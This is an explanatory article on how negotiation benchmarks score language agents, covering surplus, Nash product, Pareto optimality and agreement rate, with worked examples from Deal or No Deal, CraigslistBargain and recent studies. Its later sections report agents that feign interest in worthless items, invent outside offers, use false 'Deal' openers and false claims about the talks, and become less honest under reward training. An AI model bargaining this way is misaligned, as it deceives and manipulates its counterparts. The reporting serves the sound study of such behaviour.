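# How negotiation benchmarks for language agents score deals: deal value, agreement rate and Pareto efficiency

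## How the outcome of a negotiation becomes a score

A negotiation benchmark is a standard set of bargaining tasks for language agents, which are programs that use a large language model to read messages, decide what to do and write replies. The agent bargains over a job offer, the price of a property or a handful of small objects. Its counterpart may be a person, another model or a scripted simulator. When the talks end, the benchmark scores the result, usually on some mix of how much the agent gained, how often it closed a deal, and how much of the available value the two sides captured together.

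These measures can rank the same agents differently. An agent that ranks first on its own gains may rank last once the counterpart's result is also counted, even in a negotiation over as few as seven objects. Most of the measures come from economics and need little more than addition and multiplication.

### Private preferences and the option of walking away

Each party to a negotiation has preferences that the other cannot see. A benchmark defines each party's preferences in advance as a function that assigns a number to every possible deal. This number is the party's deal value, which economists call utility. Here u₁ is the agent's deal value and u₂ is the counterpart's.

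A deal value is hard to interpret without knowing the party's best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA), which is what it would have without a deal. Suppose a homeowner and a contractor are negotiating the price of a repair. Another firm has offered to do the same work for $1,200, and the contractor could earn $800 that day on a different job. The homeowner should therefore pay no more than $1,200, and the contractor should accept no less than $800. These limits are their reservation values, the worst terms each should accept. Any price between them leaves both better off than no deal, and this range is called the zone of possible agreement (ZOPA).

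Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, a benchmark that adapts exercises from business-school negotiation courses, set these ideas out formally. With b₁ and b₂ for the value of each side's BATNA, a party's surplus is what the deal adds to it:

s₁ = u₁ − b₁ and s₂ = u₂ − b₂

The zone of possible agreement (ZOPA) is the set of deals for which both surpluses are above zero. Zhu and colleagues exclude surpluses of exactly zero because a party who gains nothing may reasonably leave, given the effort and risk of signing. They also assign a value of minus infinity to a deal breaker, a term that a party will not accept at any price.

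The zone of possible agreement (ZOPA) can be empty even when the buyer's and seller's price limits overlap. In one scenario, the buyer wants complete freedom over how to use a site, but the seller will sell only if its current use continues. A careless agent might keep haggling over money, but no price would resolve the dispute over use, so the correct result is no deal.

### One issue or several

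In the repair example, the two sides negotiate only the price. At $1,100, the contractor's surplus is $300 and the homeowner's is $100; at $1,000, each has $200. The joint surplus, s₁ + s₂, is $400 at every price in the zone, so any dollar one side gains, the other loses. A benchmark that scored only the joint surplus would give the same score to every agent that closed such a deal.

A job offer leaves salary, start date, location and holidays all open, and the two sides seldom care about them in the same proportions. If the candidate cares most about location and the firm about the start date, each can give way on what matters less to it, and the joint surplus grows. Negotiation teachers call this value creation, as opposed to value claiming, which means taking a larger share of the surplus. Differences in belief can also create value. In a licensing scenario from Zhu and colleagues, an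 inventor expects regulators to approve an invention and the firm doubts it. The firm therefore expects to pay little for a bonus that is due only on approval, while the inventor values it highly, so a contract with a large bonus and a small upfront payment suits both.

### The measures

An agent's own deal value, u₁, is the simplest score. The other common measures combine both sides' results.

- **Joint surplus** is s₁ + s₂. The maximum that any deal in the scenario allows serves as a yardstick for efficiency.
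- **Surplus share** is one party's surplus divided by a total. Zhu and colleagues divide by the joint surplus actually achieved, s₁ / (s₁ + s₂).
- **Pareto optimality** is a yes-or-no property. A deal has it when no other deal is better for one party and no worse for the other.
- **The Nash product**, after the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining in the early 1950s, is s₁ × s₂. It rewards both a large total and an even split.
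- **Egalitarian welfare** is the smaller of the two surpluses, min(s₁, s₂).
- **The gap** is the larger surplus minus the smaller.
- **Agreement rate** belongs to a series of negotiations and is the fraction that end in a deal.

Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2011), in *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources*, define the sum of the agents' utilities, the minimum utility and Pareto optimality for agents that divide indivisible items. They treat the choice among these measures as a design decision that depends on the application. They use the minimum for a satellite that several owners have paid for jointly, because each owner should get a fair share of its use. For trade between strangers on the internet, they consider the sum more fitting because it reflects the overall profit. Benchmark designers face the same decision, but they do not always explain their choice when they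 publish scores.

Endriss and colleagues apply their formulas to deal values without subtracting a BATNA. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, do the same when they use the sum, the minimum and the product to check whether agents in a group negotiation are raising the total at one member's expense. This affects comparisons between benchmarks because subtracting a fixed BATNA can change how the product and the minimum rank deals, though not how the sum does.

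### Seven items, three deals

The following example takes its values from a dialogue in *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), where two sides divide three books, three hats and one ball. The agent values each book at 1 point, each hat at 2 and the ball at 1. The counterpart values each book at 2, each hat at 1 and the ball at 1. The full set is worth 10 points to either side. Failure to agree is worth 0 to both, so each side's surplus from a deal equals the deal's value to that side.

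Take three possible deals, with the agent's points first:

- **(9, 2):** the agent gets two books, all the hats and the ball; the counterpart gets one book.
- **(7, 6):** the agent gets all the hats and the ball; the counterpart gets all the books. This is the deal that the model and its human partner actually struck.
- **(5, 4):** the agent gets two books, one hat and the ball; the counterpart gets one book and two hats.

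| Measure | Formula | (9, 2) | (7, 6) | (5, 4) | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own deal value | u₁ | 9 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Joint surplus | s₁ + s₂ | 11 | 13 | 9 | 0 |
| Joint surplus as a share of the maximum | (s₁ + s₂) / 13 | 85% | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| Agent's share of the achieved joint surplus | s₁ / (s₁ + s₂) | 82% | 54% | 56% | undefined |
| Nash product | s₁ × s₂ | 18 | 42 | 20 | 0 |
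| Egalitarian welfare | min(s₁, s₂) | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Gap | larger − smaller | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pareto optimal | | yes | yes | no | no |

Suppose three deals are worth (9, 2), (7, 6) and (5, 4) to an agent and its partner. The agent's own deal value ranks them in that order. Joint surplus, the sum of the two values, ranks (7, 6) first with 13, followed by (9, 2) with 11 and (5, 4) with 9. The Nash product, which multiplies the two values, also ranks (7, 6) first, with 42, but puts (5, 4) second with 20 and (9, 2) third with 18.

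The product ranks (5, 4) above (9, 2) even though (5, 4) is wasteful. The agent holds two books that the counterpart values more, and the counterpart holds two hats that the agent values more. If they swap, each side gives up 2 points and receives 4, which brings them to (7, 6). But moving from (5, 4) to (9, 2) would not benefit both sides, since the counterpart would lose half its points. The product is higher at (5, 4) because going there from (9, 2) doubles the counterpart's surplus and cuts the agent's by less than half. When both surpluses are positive, the product never ranks a deal above one that is better for one side and no worse for the other. Nash's solution picks the deal with the highest product among all available deals, which is 42 here, and such a deal is always Pareto optimal. A wasteful deal can score above a Pareto-optimal one only when a benchmark uses the product to grade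 whatever deals the agents reached.

Some other rows also need careful reading. An agent scored only on its achieved share does slightly better with the wasteful (5, 4), at 56%, than with (7, 6), at 54%, although it gets two fewer points. The gap is smallest when there is no deal.

There are 32 ways to divide the seven items, and eight of them are Pareto optimal. One can trace this frontier by starting with the counterpart holding everything and moving items to the agent one at a time. The hats move first, because each is worth 2 points to the agent and 1 to the counterpart. The ball is worth the same to both and moves next. The books move last, because each is worth 1 point to the agent and 2 to the counterpart.

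| Agent gets | Counterpart gets | Points | Joint surplus | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | everything | (0, 10) | 10 | 0 |
| 1 hat | 3 books, 2 hats, ball | (2, 9) | 11 | 18 |
| 2 hats | 3 books, 1 hat, ball | (4, 8) | 12 | 32 |
| 3 hats | 3 books, ball | (6, 7) | 13 | 42 |
| 3 hats, ball | 3 books | (7, 6) | 13 | 42 |
| 3 hats, ball, 1 book | 2 books | (8, 4) | 12 | 32 |
| 3 hats, ball, 2 books | 1 book | (9, 2) | 11 | 18 |
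| everything | nothing | (10, 0) | 10 | 0 |

A deal can be Pareto optimal even if one side takes everything. The two extreme deals, where this happens, lie outside the ZOPA because one party gains nothing by signing.

The rankings also depend on the outside options and on the units. If the agent had a BATNA worth 4 points, the surpluses would be (5, 2), (3, 6) and (1, 4), with products of 10, 18 and 4, so (9, 2) would now beat (5, 4). A benchmark that multiplied the raw points would still give 18, 42 and 20. The ranking by sum depends on the units. With BATNAs of zero again, doubling all the counterpart's points doesn't change its preferences, but the sums become 13, 19 and 13, so (9, 2) no longer beats (5, 4). The products all double and keep their order. Adding two parties' points makes sense only if a point means about the same on both sides, as it does with money or when the designer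 gives both parties the same total.

### How agreement enters the average

A single deal says little about an agent, so benchmarks average over many negotiations. If an agent closes a fraction q of its talks, gets an average deal value v when it does and falls back on a BATNA worth b when it does not, its average result is:

q × v + (1 − q) × b

When failing to reach a deal scores zero (b = 0), as in the item game, an agent that insists on 9 points and gets them in half its negotiations averages 4.5. An agent that settles for 7 points and reaches a deal 90% of the time averages 6.3. The tougher agent would need to reach a deal 70% of the time to match that. But if the benchmark averages over completed deals only, the tougher agent scores 9 and the other scores 7, which reverses their ranking. For this reason, Lewis and colleagues publish both averages.

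The difference is larger for the counterpart, which averages 1 point against the tough agent and 5.4 against the milder one. The average joint surplus is 5.5 with the tough agent and 11.7 with the milder one. Both agents would still score 100% on Pareto optimality as Lewis and colleagues measure it, because they count only agreed deals, and (9, 2) and (7, 6) are both on the frontier. The result can also depend on whether surpluses are multiplied before or after averaging. For the tough agent, the average of the Nash products is 9, while the product of the two average surpluses is 4.5.

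A high agreement rate does not by itself show that an agent negotiates well, because an agent that accepts every offer will reach 100%, even in scenarios where it should walk away. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) argues that the no-deal outcome, and each party's right to prefer it, are part of what defines a bargaining problem, so a single agreement rate cannot measure an agent's overall performance. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, most models almost never accepted less than their BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement), but Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 2.5% of cases and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 in 5.0%. The researchers suggest that a bias towards closing deals may be the cause.

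A tough agent can close half its talks or nearly all of them, depending on its opponent. In self-play, which Zhu and colleagues call mirror-play, a model negotiates with a copy of itself, and in cross-play it meets a different model. Self-play suits measures of joint surplus, but it can't show how strong a bargainer the model is, because both shares go to the same model and must add up to 100%. Cross-play does show differences in strength, and Zhu and colleagues fit a statistical model to the resulting shares to rank the models, though the ranks are relative to the pool of opponents. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) tests every model against every other as both buyer and seller, partly because some models lead their opponents to accept deals worse than walking away. A test against one fixed opponent would not show which models have that effect.

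### Claiming hard and exploiting the counterpart

An agent can reach (9, 2) in different ways. It might bargain hard but honestly, opening with a demand for everything except one book, declining to reveal its own values, and repeating the demand until the counterpart gives in. It might instead falsely claim that another partner has already promised it items worth nine points. Or it might notice that the counterpart has added up its points wrongly and hurry it into signing. Here, exploiting the counterpart means claiming value through deception, pressure or the counterpart's mistakes.

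Every measure in the table depends only on the two final surpluses, so an honest negotiation and a dishonest one that both end at (9, 2) get the same score on each measure. No other formula using only those two numbers would separate them. The closest exception is a deal that leaves one party below its BATNA, which suggests that something went wrong for that party, though the cause could be a lie or poor arithmetic.

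Measures of joint welfare also do not reliably reveal deception. Lewis and colleagues print a dialogue over four books, two hats and a ball in which their model valued the hats at 5 points each and the other items at nothing. The model first asked for everything except the ball. When the human partner refused, it gave up the books and ended with 10 points to the partner's 6. Lewis and colleagues class this as deception because the model feigned interest in worthless items so that it could concede them later. Yet the deal is Pareto optimal, and no other division of those items has a higher joint surplus, Nash product or egalitarian welfare. The case is also less clear-cut than the label suggests, because an opening demand is not a false statement, and the human partner said the ball was worth nothing to them when it was worth 2 points.

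Fabricated outside offers are easier to classify. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that some models, most of all OpenAI's o4-mini, invented BATNAs to strengthen their position. Detecting this requires the transcript, the private facts behind it, and usually a second language model as judge. Zhu and colleagues used such a judge, checked it against human annotators, and compared lying with results in 3,270 multi-issue deals between models. A party that lied more than its counterpart tended to take a larger share, by about 1.9 percentage points for each standard deviation of difference in lie rates. This association is modest and does not prove that lying caused the larger share. Differences in the two sides' calculation accuracy had no detectable relation to the split, so there is little sign that agents in these deals profited from each other's arithmetic errors.

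Agents can also reach a good outcome with little strategy. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) finds that agents often work out early what the other side wants but then fail to use that knowledge when trading concessions, and that opening offers strongly influence the result. It warns against inferring strategic skill from the final deal.

The choice of score matters most when developers use it to train agents. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a judge with access to both sides' private information rated honesty separately from bargaining gains. When agents were scored on their own gain, reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a higher score, made them better bargainers but less honest. Training buyer and seller together produced outcomes that favoured the seller and reduced the two sides' total welfare below that of the untrained agents.

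## Deal or No Deal: points, agreement and Pareto optimality

The game with books, hats and balls comes from a 2017 experiment in which Lewis and colleagues at Facebook AI Research trained small neural networks to negotiate in English. They scored four agents on points, agreement rate and Pareto optimality. One agent ranked first on two of these measures and last on the third.

### The task

Each scenario has five to seven items of three types. Both players see the same pool, but each has private values for the items. These values are random, subject to three constraints: the whole pool is worth 10 points to each player, every item is worth something to at least one of them, and some items are worth something to both. The players therefore cannot both get 10 points.

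The two players exchange typed messages until one of them marks the deal as done. Each then separately enters the division they think they agreed on, and if the entries conflict, both score zero. After ten turns they may also give up, which scores zero. The agreement rate therefore depends on understanding as well as willingness to settle, because conflicting entries count the same as giving up.

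Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 dialogues between workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The dialogues covered 2,236 scenarios, 252 of which were kept for testing. People agreed in 80.1% of the dialogues, averaged 6.0 points, and reached a Pareto-optimal division in 76.9% of their deals. Workers earned 15 cents per dialogue, plus a 5-cent bonus for a maximal score. A worker who settled for 6 points earned no more than one who walked away, so the human agreement rate may be lower than it would be with real money at stake.

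### Four agents and their rankings

The imitation agent learned only to predict what people wrote, and it compromised too readily. Lewis and colleagues tried two ways of making it bargain harder. One was reinforcement learning, in which the agent practised against a frozen copy of the imitation agent and was rewarded for its own points. They froze the copy because the language drifted away from English when both sides kept learning. The other was a planning method called rollouts. Before each message, the agent drafts ten candidates, simulates five complete continuations of the dialogue for each, and sends the candidate with the best expected score. A fourth agent combined the two methods, neither of which gives any weight to the counterpart's points.

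Each agent then negotiated with Mechanical Turk workers, who were told their partners were people. In the table, bold marks the highest figure in each row, and the rows marked "arithmetic" are calculated from the published figures.

| Result against people | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Rollouts | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's points, agreed deals | 6.2 | 6.4 | 7.1 | **8.0** |
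| Counterpart's points, agreed deals | **7.6** | 7.5 | 7.4 | 7.1 |
| Agent's points, all dialogues | 4.7 | 4.3 | **5.2** | 4.6 |
| Counterpart's points, all dialogues | **5.8** | 5.0 | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| Agreement rate | **76.5%** | 67.3% | 72.1% | 57.2% |
| Pareto optimal, agreed deals | 66.2% | 69.1% | 78.3% | **82.4%** |
| Joint points, all dialogues (arithmetic) | 10.5 | 9.3 | **10.6** | 8.8 |
| Pareto-optimal deals, share of all dialogues (arithmetic) | 51% | 47% | **56%** | 47% |

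The combined agent earns the most points in agreed deals, followed by the rollouts, reinforcement learning and imitation agents. The agents rank in the same order on Pareto optimality among agreed deals. The imitation agent has the highest agreement rate, followed by the rollouts, reinforcement learning and combined agents. Over all dialogues, the rollouts agent earns the most points, followed by the imitation, combined and reinforcement learning agents.

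Rollouts also does best on the measures that count both sides and every dialogue, though its lead over imitation in joint points is within rounding error. It has the highest score for the worse-off side (5.2, against 4.7 with imitation) and the most Pareto-optimal deals per negotiation started. The combined agent is the only one that outscored its human partners over all dialogues (4.6 to 4.2), and it produced the fewest joint points.

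### What an average over agreed deals leaves out

The combined agent averaged 8.0 points, but only over the 57.2% of dialogues in which its partner accepted a deal. People often took zero points rather than give in, and the 8.0 average excludes those zeros. The agent's dialogues with people averaged 7.2 turns, compared with 5.3 for the imitation agent, and Lewis and colleagues attribute its extra failures to its more aggressive tactics. To match the rollouts agent's average of 5.2 points over all dialogues, the combined agent would have needed to reach a deal in 65% of its dialogues while still averaging 8.0 points per deal.

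The counterpart's loss is also easy to miss if only agreed deals are counted. In those deals, people scored 7.1 points against the combined agent and 7.6 against the imitation agent, a difference of half a point. Over all dialogues, the difference is 1.6 points.

Excluding failed negotiations also changes the mix of scenarios. Hua, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Game-theoretic LLM*, sorted human dialogues from the original test set by how similar the two players' values were. People reached a deal in 54% of the 13 cases with the most similar values and 74% of the 217 cases with the least similar. Deals are more common when the two sides want different things, which makes a good division easier to find. Some of the combined agent's high Pareto rate may come from this selection, since its partners walked out of so many talks.

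The human average of 6.0 is hard to interpret because Lewis and colleagues do not say whether it counts failed negotiations as zero or leaves them out. It probably counts them as zero. If it covered only agreed deals, two people would have averaged 12 points together per deal, less than the 13.8 that even the imitation agent and its human partners made.

Averaging over all dialogues assumes that failure is worth nothing. If each side had a BATNA worth about 4 points and behaved exactly as before, the combined agent would match rollouts, because it would fall back on those 4 points more often. With a BATNA worth more than that, it would lead. The ranking by own points therefore depends on the designers' choice to score failure as zero.

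### Practice partners and people

Lewis and colleagues also tested all four agents against the imitation agent, and the combined agent scored highest on every measure. It averaged 8.3 points over all dialogues, agreed in 94.4% of them, and reached a Pareto-optimal division in 74.8% of its deals. It also had the highest joint points over all dialogues, a calculated 12.5 against 12.4 for the rollouts agent. With people, the same agent had the lowest agreement rate and the fewest joint points.

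The agent trained to maximise points had practised against the imitation agent, which gave in to persistence. Agents that trained or planned for points tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn, which worked better on the imitation agent than on people. In a benchmark that used only the imitation agent as the partner, harder bargaining would have appeared to raise both the agreement rate and the two sides' combined points.

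In *IB-RL*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in much newer models, using 1,000 test cases from the original data. They trained Qwen-3.5-9B, a language model with about nine billion parameters, against a fixed partner of the same kind. The trained model reached a deal with that partner in 89.7% of negotiations and took 76% of the pool's value in the average deal. Against DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it had not faced in training, it reached a deal in 59.6% of negotiations and took 32% of the value. If failed negotiations count as zero, its average score fell from 6.8 points out of 10 to 1.9 (calculated from these figures).

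Their remedy is to train both sides at once, rewarding each for its own points, so that neither can specialise in negotiating with a fixed partner. One agent trained this way reached a deal with DeepSeek V4 Pro in 98.4% of talks. GLM-5.2, a general-purpose model that they only prompted, did so in 84.4%, but its deals were worth more, at 94% of the maximum joint value against the trained agent's 87%. Over all talks, the prompted model's own score works out higher, at 6.2 points to 5.7, while the trained agent achieves more joint value, at 86% of the maximum to 80%. Wang and colleagues count a reply that is still malformed after two retries as no deal, so part of the difference in agreement rates may come from formatting.

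People negotiate differently when they are paid for each point. In *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023), participants were paid this way and took turns proposing divisions. Pairs of people reached a deal in 482 of 483 games, and people playing against trained agents did so in 96.2% of 547 games, compared with 80.1% in the 2017 dialogues. Formal proposals may account for some of the difference, since they leave little room for players to give conflicting accounts of the deal.

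That experiment compared five agents, and the leader again depended on the measure. An agent trained in self-play earned the most for itself, 6.50 points, and left its human partners with 5.86. An agent chosen for fairness, which planned for the product of both sides' points, earned 5.98 and left people with 7.39. It came first on combined points and on the Nash product. The 95% confidence intervals overlap for the two agents' own points but not for their partners' points, so the agents differed more clearly in what they left their partners than in what they earned. The two agents that the researchers had picked as the most competitive after matches between programs earned the fewest points of the five against people.

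### Feigned interest and a stubborn deal

The feigned interest in worthless books, described earlier, was one of "numerous cases" of the tactic that Lewis and colleagues found, though they give no count. Nobody had programmed the tactic. People in the training dialogues were generally honest, so a model that only imitates them is unlikely to produce a deceptive message. Rollouts can still favour one because they select messages by expected points. The combined agent also often began messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated its human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest that it had learned from the dialogues that people rarely keep bargaining after those words.

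Newer evidence suggests that payouts are a poor guide to conduct in general. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in seven negotiation games, including this one. A language-model judge checked for false statements about the state of the talks, invented urgency and offers outside the rules. Agents used such tactics on their counterparts in 2.6% of cases when they worked alone and in 5.5% when an agent could consult a simulated user. This conduct barely correlated with the agent's own payout. The judge did not check for feigned interest, so the study does not show whether that tactic raises an agent's payout.

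Hard bargaining can produce an uneven deal that is still Pareto optimal. Lewis and colleagues give an example of their agent "stubbornly negotiating until it achieves a good outcome", in which the agent scores 10 points and the person scores 6. The pool held one book, one hat and three balls. The agent valued the book at 6, the hat at 4 and the balls at nothing, while the person valued the book at 3, the hat at 1 and each ball at 2. The agent got the book and the hat and the person got the balls, so the person could not have scored more without lowering the agent's score.

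The agent opened by asking for the book and the hat and offering all the balls. The person refused and proposed to take only the book, which would have given the agent 4 points and the person 3. The agent repeated its demand, the person checked that all the balls were included, and they agreed to the agent's original terms. Because the agent held out, the person got 6 points instead of the 3 they would have had under their own proposal.

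There are 16 ways to divide these items, and three of them are enough to test the deal:

| Division | Agent | Person | Joint points | Nash product | Smaller score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal reached: agent takes book and hat | 10 | 6 | 16 | 60 | 6 |
| Agent takes the book only | 6 | 7 | 13 | 42 | 6 |
| Person's proposal: agent takes hat and balls | 4 | 3 | 7 | 12 | 3 |

Each item went to the side that valued it more, so no other division has a higher total. The deal also has the highest Nash product of the 16 possible divisions, and none gives the worse-off side more than 6 points. If the hat went to the person instead, the agent would lose 4 points and the person would gain 1, shrinking the gap between them from 4 points to 1. A benchmark that penalised uneven results would score that division higher, although its total is lower and its worse-off side still gets only 6. The 10-to-6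 split reflects what the two sides happened to want, and the transcript shows no deception.

### Rescoring for envy

Hua and colleagues added a fairness test to the same data. A division is envy-free when neither side, by its own values, would prefer the other's bundle. The whole pool is worth 10 points to each player, so a player envies the other only when their own bundle is worth less than 5 points to them. The stubborn deal passes, with scores of 10 and 6. A 9-to-2 deal fails, even when it is Pareto optimal, because one player gets less than 5.

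Lewis and colleagues collected the dialogues. Hua and colleagues count 1,052 in the test set, compared with 526 in the original paper, probably because the dataset includes each dialogue twice, once from each player's side.

Their rates imply that people made 160 deals in the 217 cases of the widest group, of which 148 were envy-free and 120 were Pareto optimal. People therefore failed to find all the available value more often than they failed to share it acceptably. In the 13 cases with the closest values, all seven deals were Pareto optimal but only four were envy-free. When both players want the same things, almost any division is Pareto optimal, because one side can gain only at the other's expense. A high Pareto rate gives little information in such cases, but envy-freeness can still distinguish a fair deal from a lopsided one.

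Hua and colleagues then had pairs of identical models negotiate 44 hard cases, in which the two sides had similar values and at least one division was envy-free. The models date from 2024, and newer ones have since replaced them. The human row comes from the 2017 dialogues. The best possible joint score averages 12.5.

| Negotiators | Agreement | Joint points, all talks | Envy-free, all talks | Pareto optimal, all talks | Pareto optimal, agreed deals (arithmetic) |
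|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 11.1 | 70% | 70% | 74% |
| o1 | 75% | 8.8 | 48% | 45% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 7.1 | 39% | 41% | 64% |
| People | 68% | 6.6 | 45% | 43% | 63% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 48% | 5.7 | 27% | 36% | 76% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads on every measure that counts all negotiations, and Claude 3 Opus is last on all of them. Among agreed deals only, Opus ranks first on both Pareto optimality and joint points per deal (11.9 against Sonnet's 11.6). Opus made only 21 deals, so its lead is not meaningful, but averaging over agreed deals would still have moved it from last place to first.

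Hua and colleagues gave the agents a procedure to make them fairer. An agent following it estimates the other side's values, looks for the division that is best for itself among those that could leave neither side envious, and revises its estimate after each refusal. When both sides followed the procedure, every negotiation ended in a deal and joint points rose to between 12.1 and 12.3.

When only one agent used the procedure, the results depended on the model. Averaged over both seats, a Sonnet agent using it against an ordinary Sonnet agent earned 5.3 points, down from 5.6 when neither used it, while the pair's total rose from 11.1 to 11.8 (calculated). Whether the procedure helped therefore depends on whether the measure is the agent's own points or the pair's total. GPT-4o and Opus agents earned more when they alone used it, going from 3.6 to 3.9 points and from 2.9 to 4.8 respectively,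 as their agreement rates rose.

Hua and colleagues conclude that two Sonnet agents face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by dropping the procedure whatever the other does, though both would gain if both kept it. This conclusion depends on a score of 5.07 for the second player when it alone follows the procedure. Their own results for those games give 5.70, which, unlike 5.07, fits the reported total of 12.09. If the second player also dropped the procedure, it would earn 5.57. With the corrected score, it therefore does slightly better by keeping the procedure, so the game is not a prisoner's dilemma.

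## CraigslistBargain: a price scale on which one side's gain is the other's loss

A buyer and a seller who haggle over a single price cannot trade concessions the way players of Deal or No Deal can. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduced CraigslistBargain, a benchmark for this kind of haggling, and tested nine agents on both games. Two of the agents got their full target price on average in the deals they closed, but more than two-thirds of people refused to deal with them. They rank first or near the bottom depending on the score given to a failed negotiation.

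### Listings, targets and scores

He et al. built CraigslistBargain from 1,402 listings on the San Francisco Bay Area pages of Craigslist, a classified-advertising website. The listings covered housing, furniture, cars, bikes, phones and electronics. Workers on Mechanical Turk played the buyers and sellers, producing 6,682 dialogues averaging 9.2 turns each.

Both players see the description and the listing price. Only the buyer sees a target price, which is 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 times the listing price. Either player can submit a price for the other to accept or reject, and either can quit without a deal.

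The deal value is a straight-line function of the price. The buyer scores 1 at the target, the seller scores 1 at the listing price, and both score 0 halfway between. With L for the listing price, T for the buyer's target and p for the agreed price:

buyer's score = ((L + T)/2 − p) / ((L − T)/2), and seller's score = −(buyer's score)

In one of the published dialogues, a ten-year-old television is listed at $275 and the buyer's target is $192. The midpoint is $233.50, which is $41.50 from either end. The buyer opened at $150, the seller countered with $245 and free delivery, and they settled on $225 with delivery. That price is $8.50 below the midpoint, so the buyer scores 8.50 / 41.50, or about +0.20, and the seller scores about −0.20.

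The score depends heavily on the target the designers assigned. The same $225 purchase would score −0.27 with a target of half the listing price and +2.64 with a target of 0.9 times the listing price, because a buyer who beats the target scores above 1. Each dollar counts for five times as much with the highest target as with the lowest, so an average over many scenarios gives extra weight to those with the least room between target and listing price.

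### A total that never changes

As in the repair example, joint welfare is the same at every price, and here the two scores always add up to zero. Every agreed price is therefore Pareto optimal, whether the buyer agent pays the full listing price or half of it.

He and colleagues also report fairness, defined as the negative of the absolute difference between the two scores. Since one score is always the negative of the other, fairness in a single deal is −2 times the absolute value of the agent's score, or −0.41 for the television deal. Egalitarian welfare is half the fairness value. For an agreed deal, both measures can be calculated from the agent's own score, so neither adds information.

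The published fairness figures contain even less information. In all ten rows of the results, fairness equals −2 times the absolute value of the average score, so He and colleagues evidently calculated it from averages rather than deal by deal. An agent that scored +1 on one deal and −1 on the next would average 0 and appear perfectly fair, although both deals were lopsided.

Price-only games are useful for measuring bargaining strength, and Zhu and colleagues include two in PieArena for that reason. CraigslistBargain is not strictly price-only, because its players often negotiated over more than the price. The television's buyer got free delivery, which the score does not count. Another pair, shown on Stanford NLP's project page, *CoCoA Collaborative Communicating Agents*, settle on $260 for the same television with a DVD player and some movies included. If that buyer also had a target of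 $192, the deal scores −0.64, however much the extras were worth to them. Such extras can create value, as they do in contracts with several terms, but a score based on price alone leaves that value out.

Like the measures described earlier, the score does not reflect how a player obtained the price. The workers were role-playing, with no real purchase to make, and He et al. encouraged them to embellish the items. The researchers also list persuasion techniques found in the dialogues, including appeals to sympathy, such as a buyer saying the item is for a sick mother.

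### Nine agents and their human partners

The nine agents are either word-based or act-based. Word-based agents generate replies one word at a time, as the 2017 agents did. In act-based agents, a parser reduces each incoming message to a short code, so that "How about 150?" becomes propose(price=150). A manager then uses the sequence of codes so far to choose the next move, and a generator retrieves a fitting sentence from the human dialogues and inserts the price. This design lets reinforcement learning change the strategy without altering the wording.

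He and colleagues first trained an agent of each family to imitate people. They then used reinforcement learning to train further versions, each for one of three goals: the agent's own score (utility), equal outcomes (fairness) or long conversations. Every version received a reward of −1 when it failed to reach a deal. The ninth agent combined a learned choice of moves with hand-written rules. It split the difference between the two current proposals and rejected offers worse than its bottom line.

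Mechanical Turk workers chatted with a randomly assigned agent or with another worker, then rated their partner from 1 to 5 on whether it had behaved like a reasonable human. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published figures.

| Negotiator | Human-likeness | Own score per deal | Agreement | All chats, no deal = 0 | All chats, no deal = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | −0.07 | 91% | −0.06 | −0.15 |
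| Imitation, words | 3.0 | −0.32 | 75% | −0.24 | −0.49 |
| Imitation, acts | 3.3 | 0.06 | 84% | 0.05 | −0.11 |
| Acts with rules | 3.6 | 0.23 | 75% | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| Utility-trained, words | 1.7 | 1.00 | 31% | 0.31 | −0.38 |
| Utility-trained, acts | 2.8 | 1.00 | 22% | 0.22 | −0.56 |
| Fairness-trained, words | 1.8 | −0.62 | 75% | −0.47 | −0.72 |
| Fairness-trained, acts | 3.0 | −0.28 | 68% | −0.19 | −0.51 |
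| Length-trained, words | 1.9 | −0.79 | 85% | −0.67 | −0.82 |
| Length-trained, acts | 3.0 | 0.89 | 40% | 0.36 | −0.24 |

The published scores almost certainly cover only agreed deals, since an agent that fails to reach a deal in 78% of its chats could hardly average exactly 1.00 if the failures counted. Scored this way, the two utility-trained agents tie for first, far ahead of the rule-assisted agent at 0.23.

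If a failed negotiation scores 0, the utility-trained agents drop to second and third, still ahead of the rule-assisted agent. If it scores −1, the value used in training, the rule-assisted agent comes first and the utility-trained agents fall to fifth and eighth of ten. Under that scoring, an agent that got its target price in every deal would need to close 46% of its chats to match the rule-assisted agent. The act-based utility agent loses its lead over the rule-assisted agent once a failed negotiation scores below about −0.09.

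Scoring no deal as 0 is strange, because each side also gets 0 from a deal at the midpoint price. If walking away were worth 0 to both sides, no price could leave both better off, and there would be no zone of possible agreement. If walking away is worth −1 to each side, the zone runs from the buyer's target to the listing price, and every deal in it has a joint surplus of 2. The average joint surplus per chat is then twice the agreement rate. By that measure the best program is the word-based agent trained for length, which closed 85% of its chats but repeated itself constantly and conceded more per deal than any other agent.

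### Missing reservation prices

Choosing properly between these values would require each player's reservation value, which the dataset lacks. A target is only the price a player aims for. The *Dataset Card for CraigslistBargains* on Hugging Face, a site that hosts machine-learning datasets, lists a "Bottomline" field for each player, but in its example entry the field is "None" for both.

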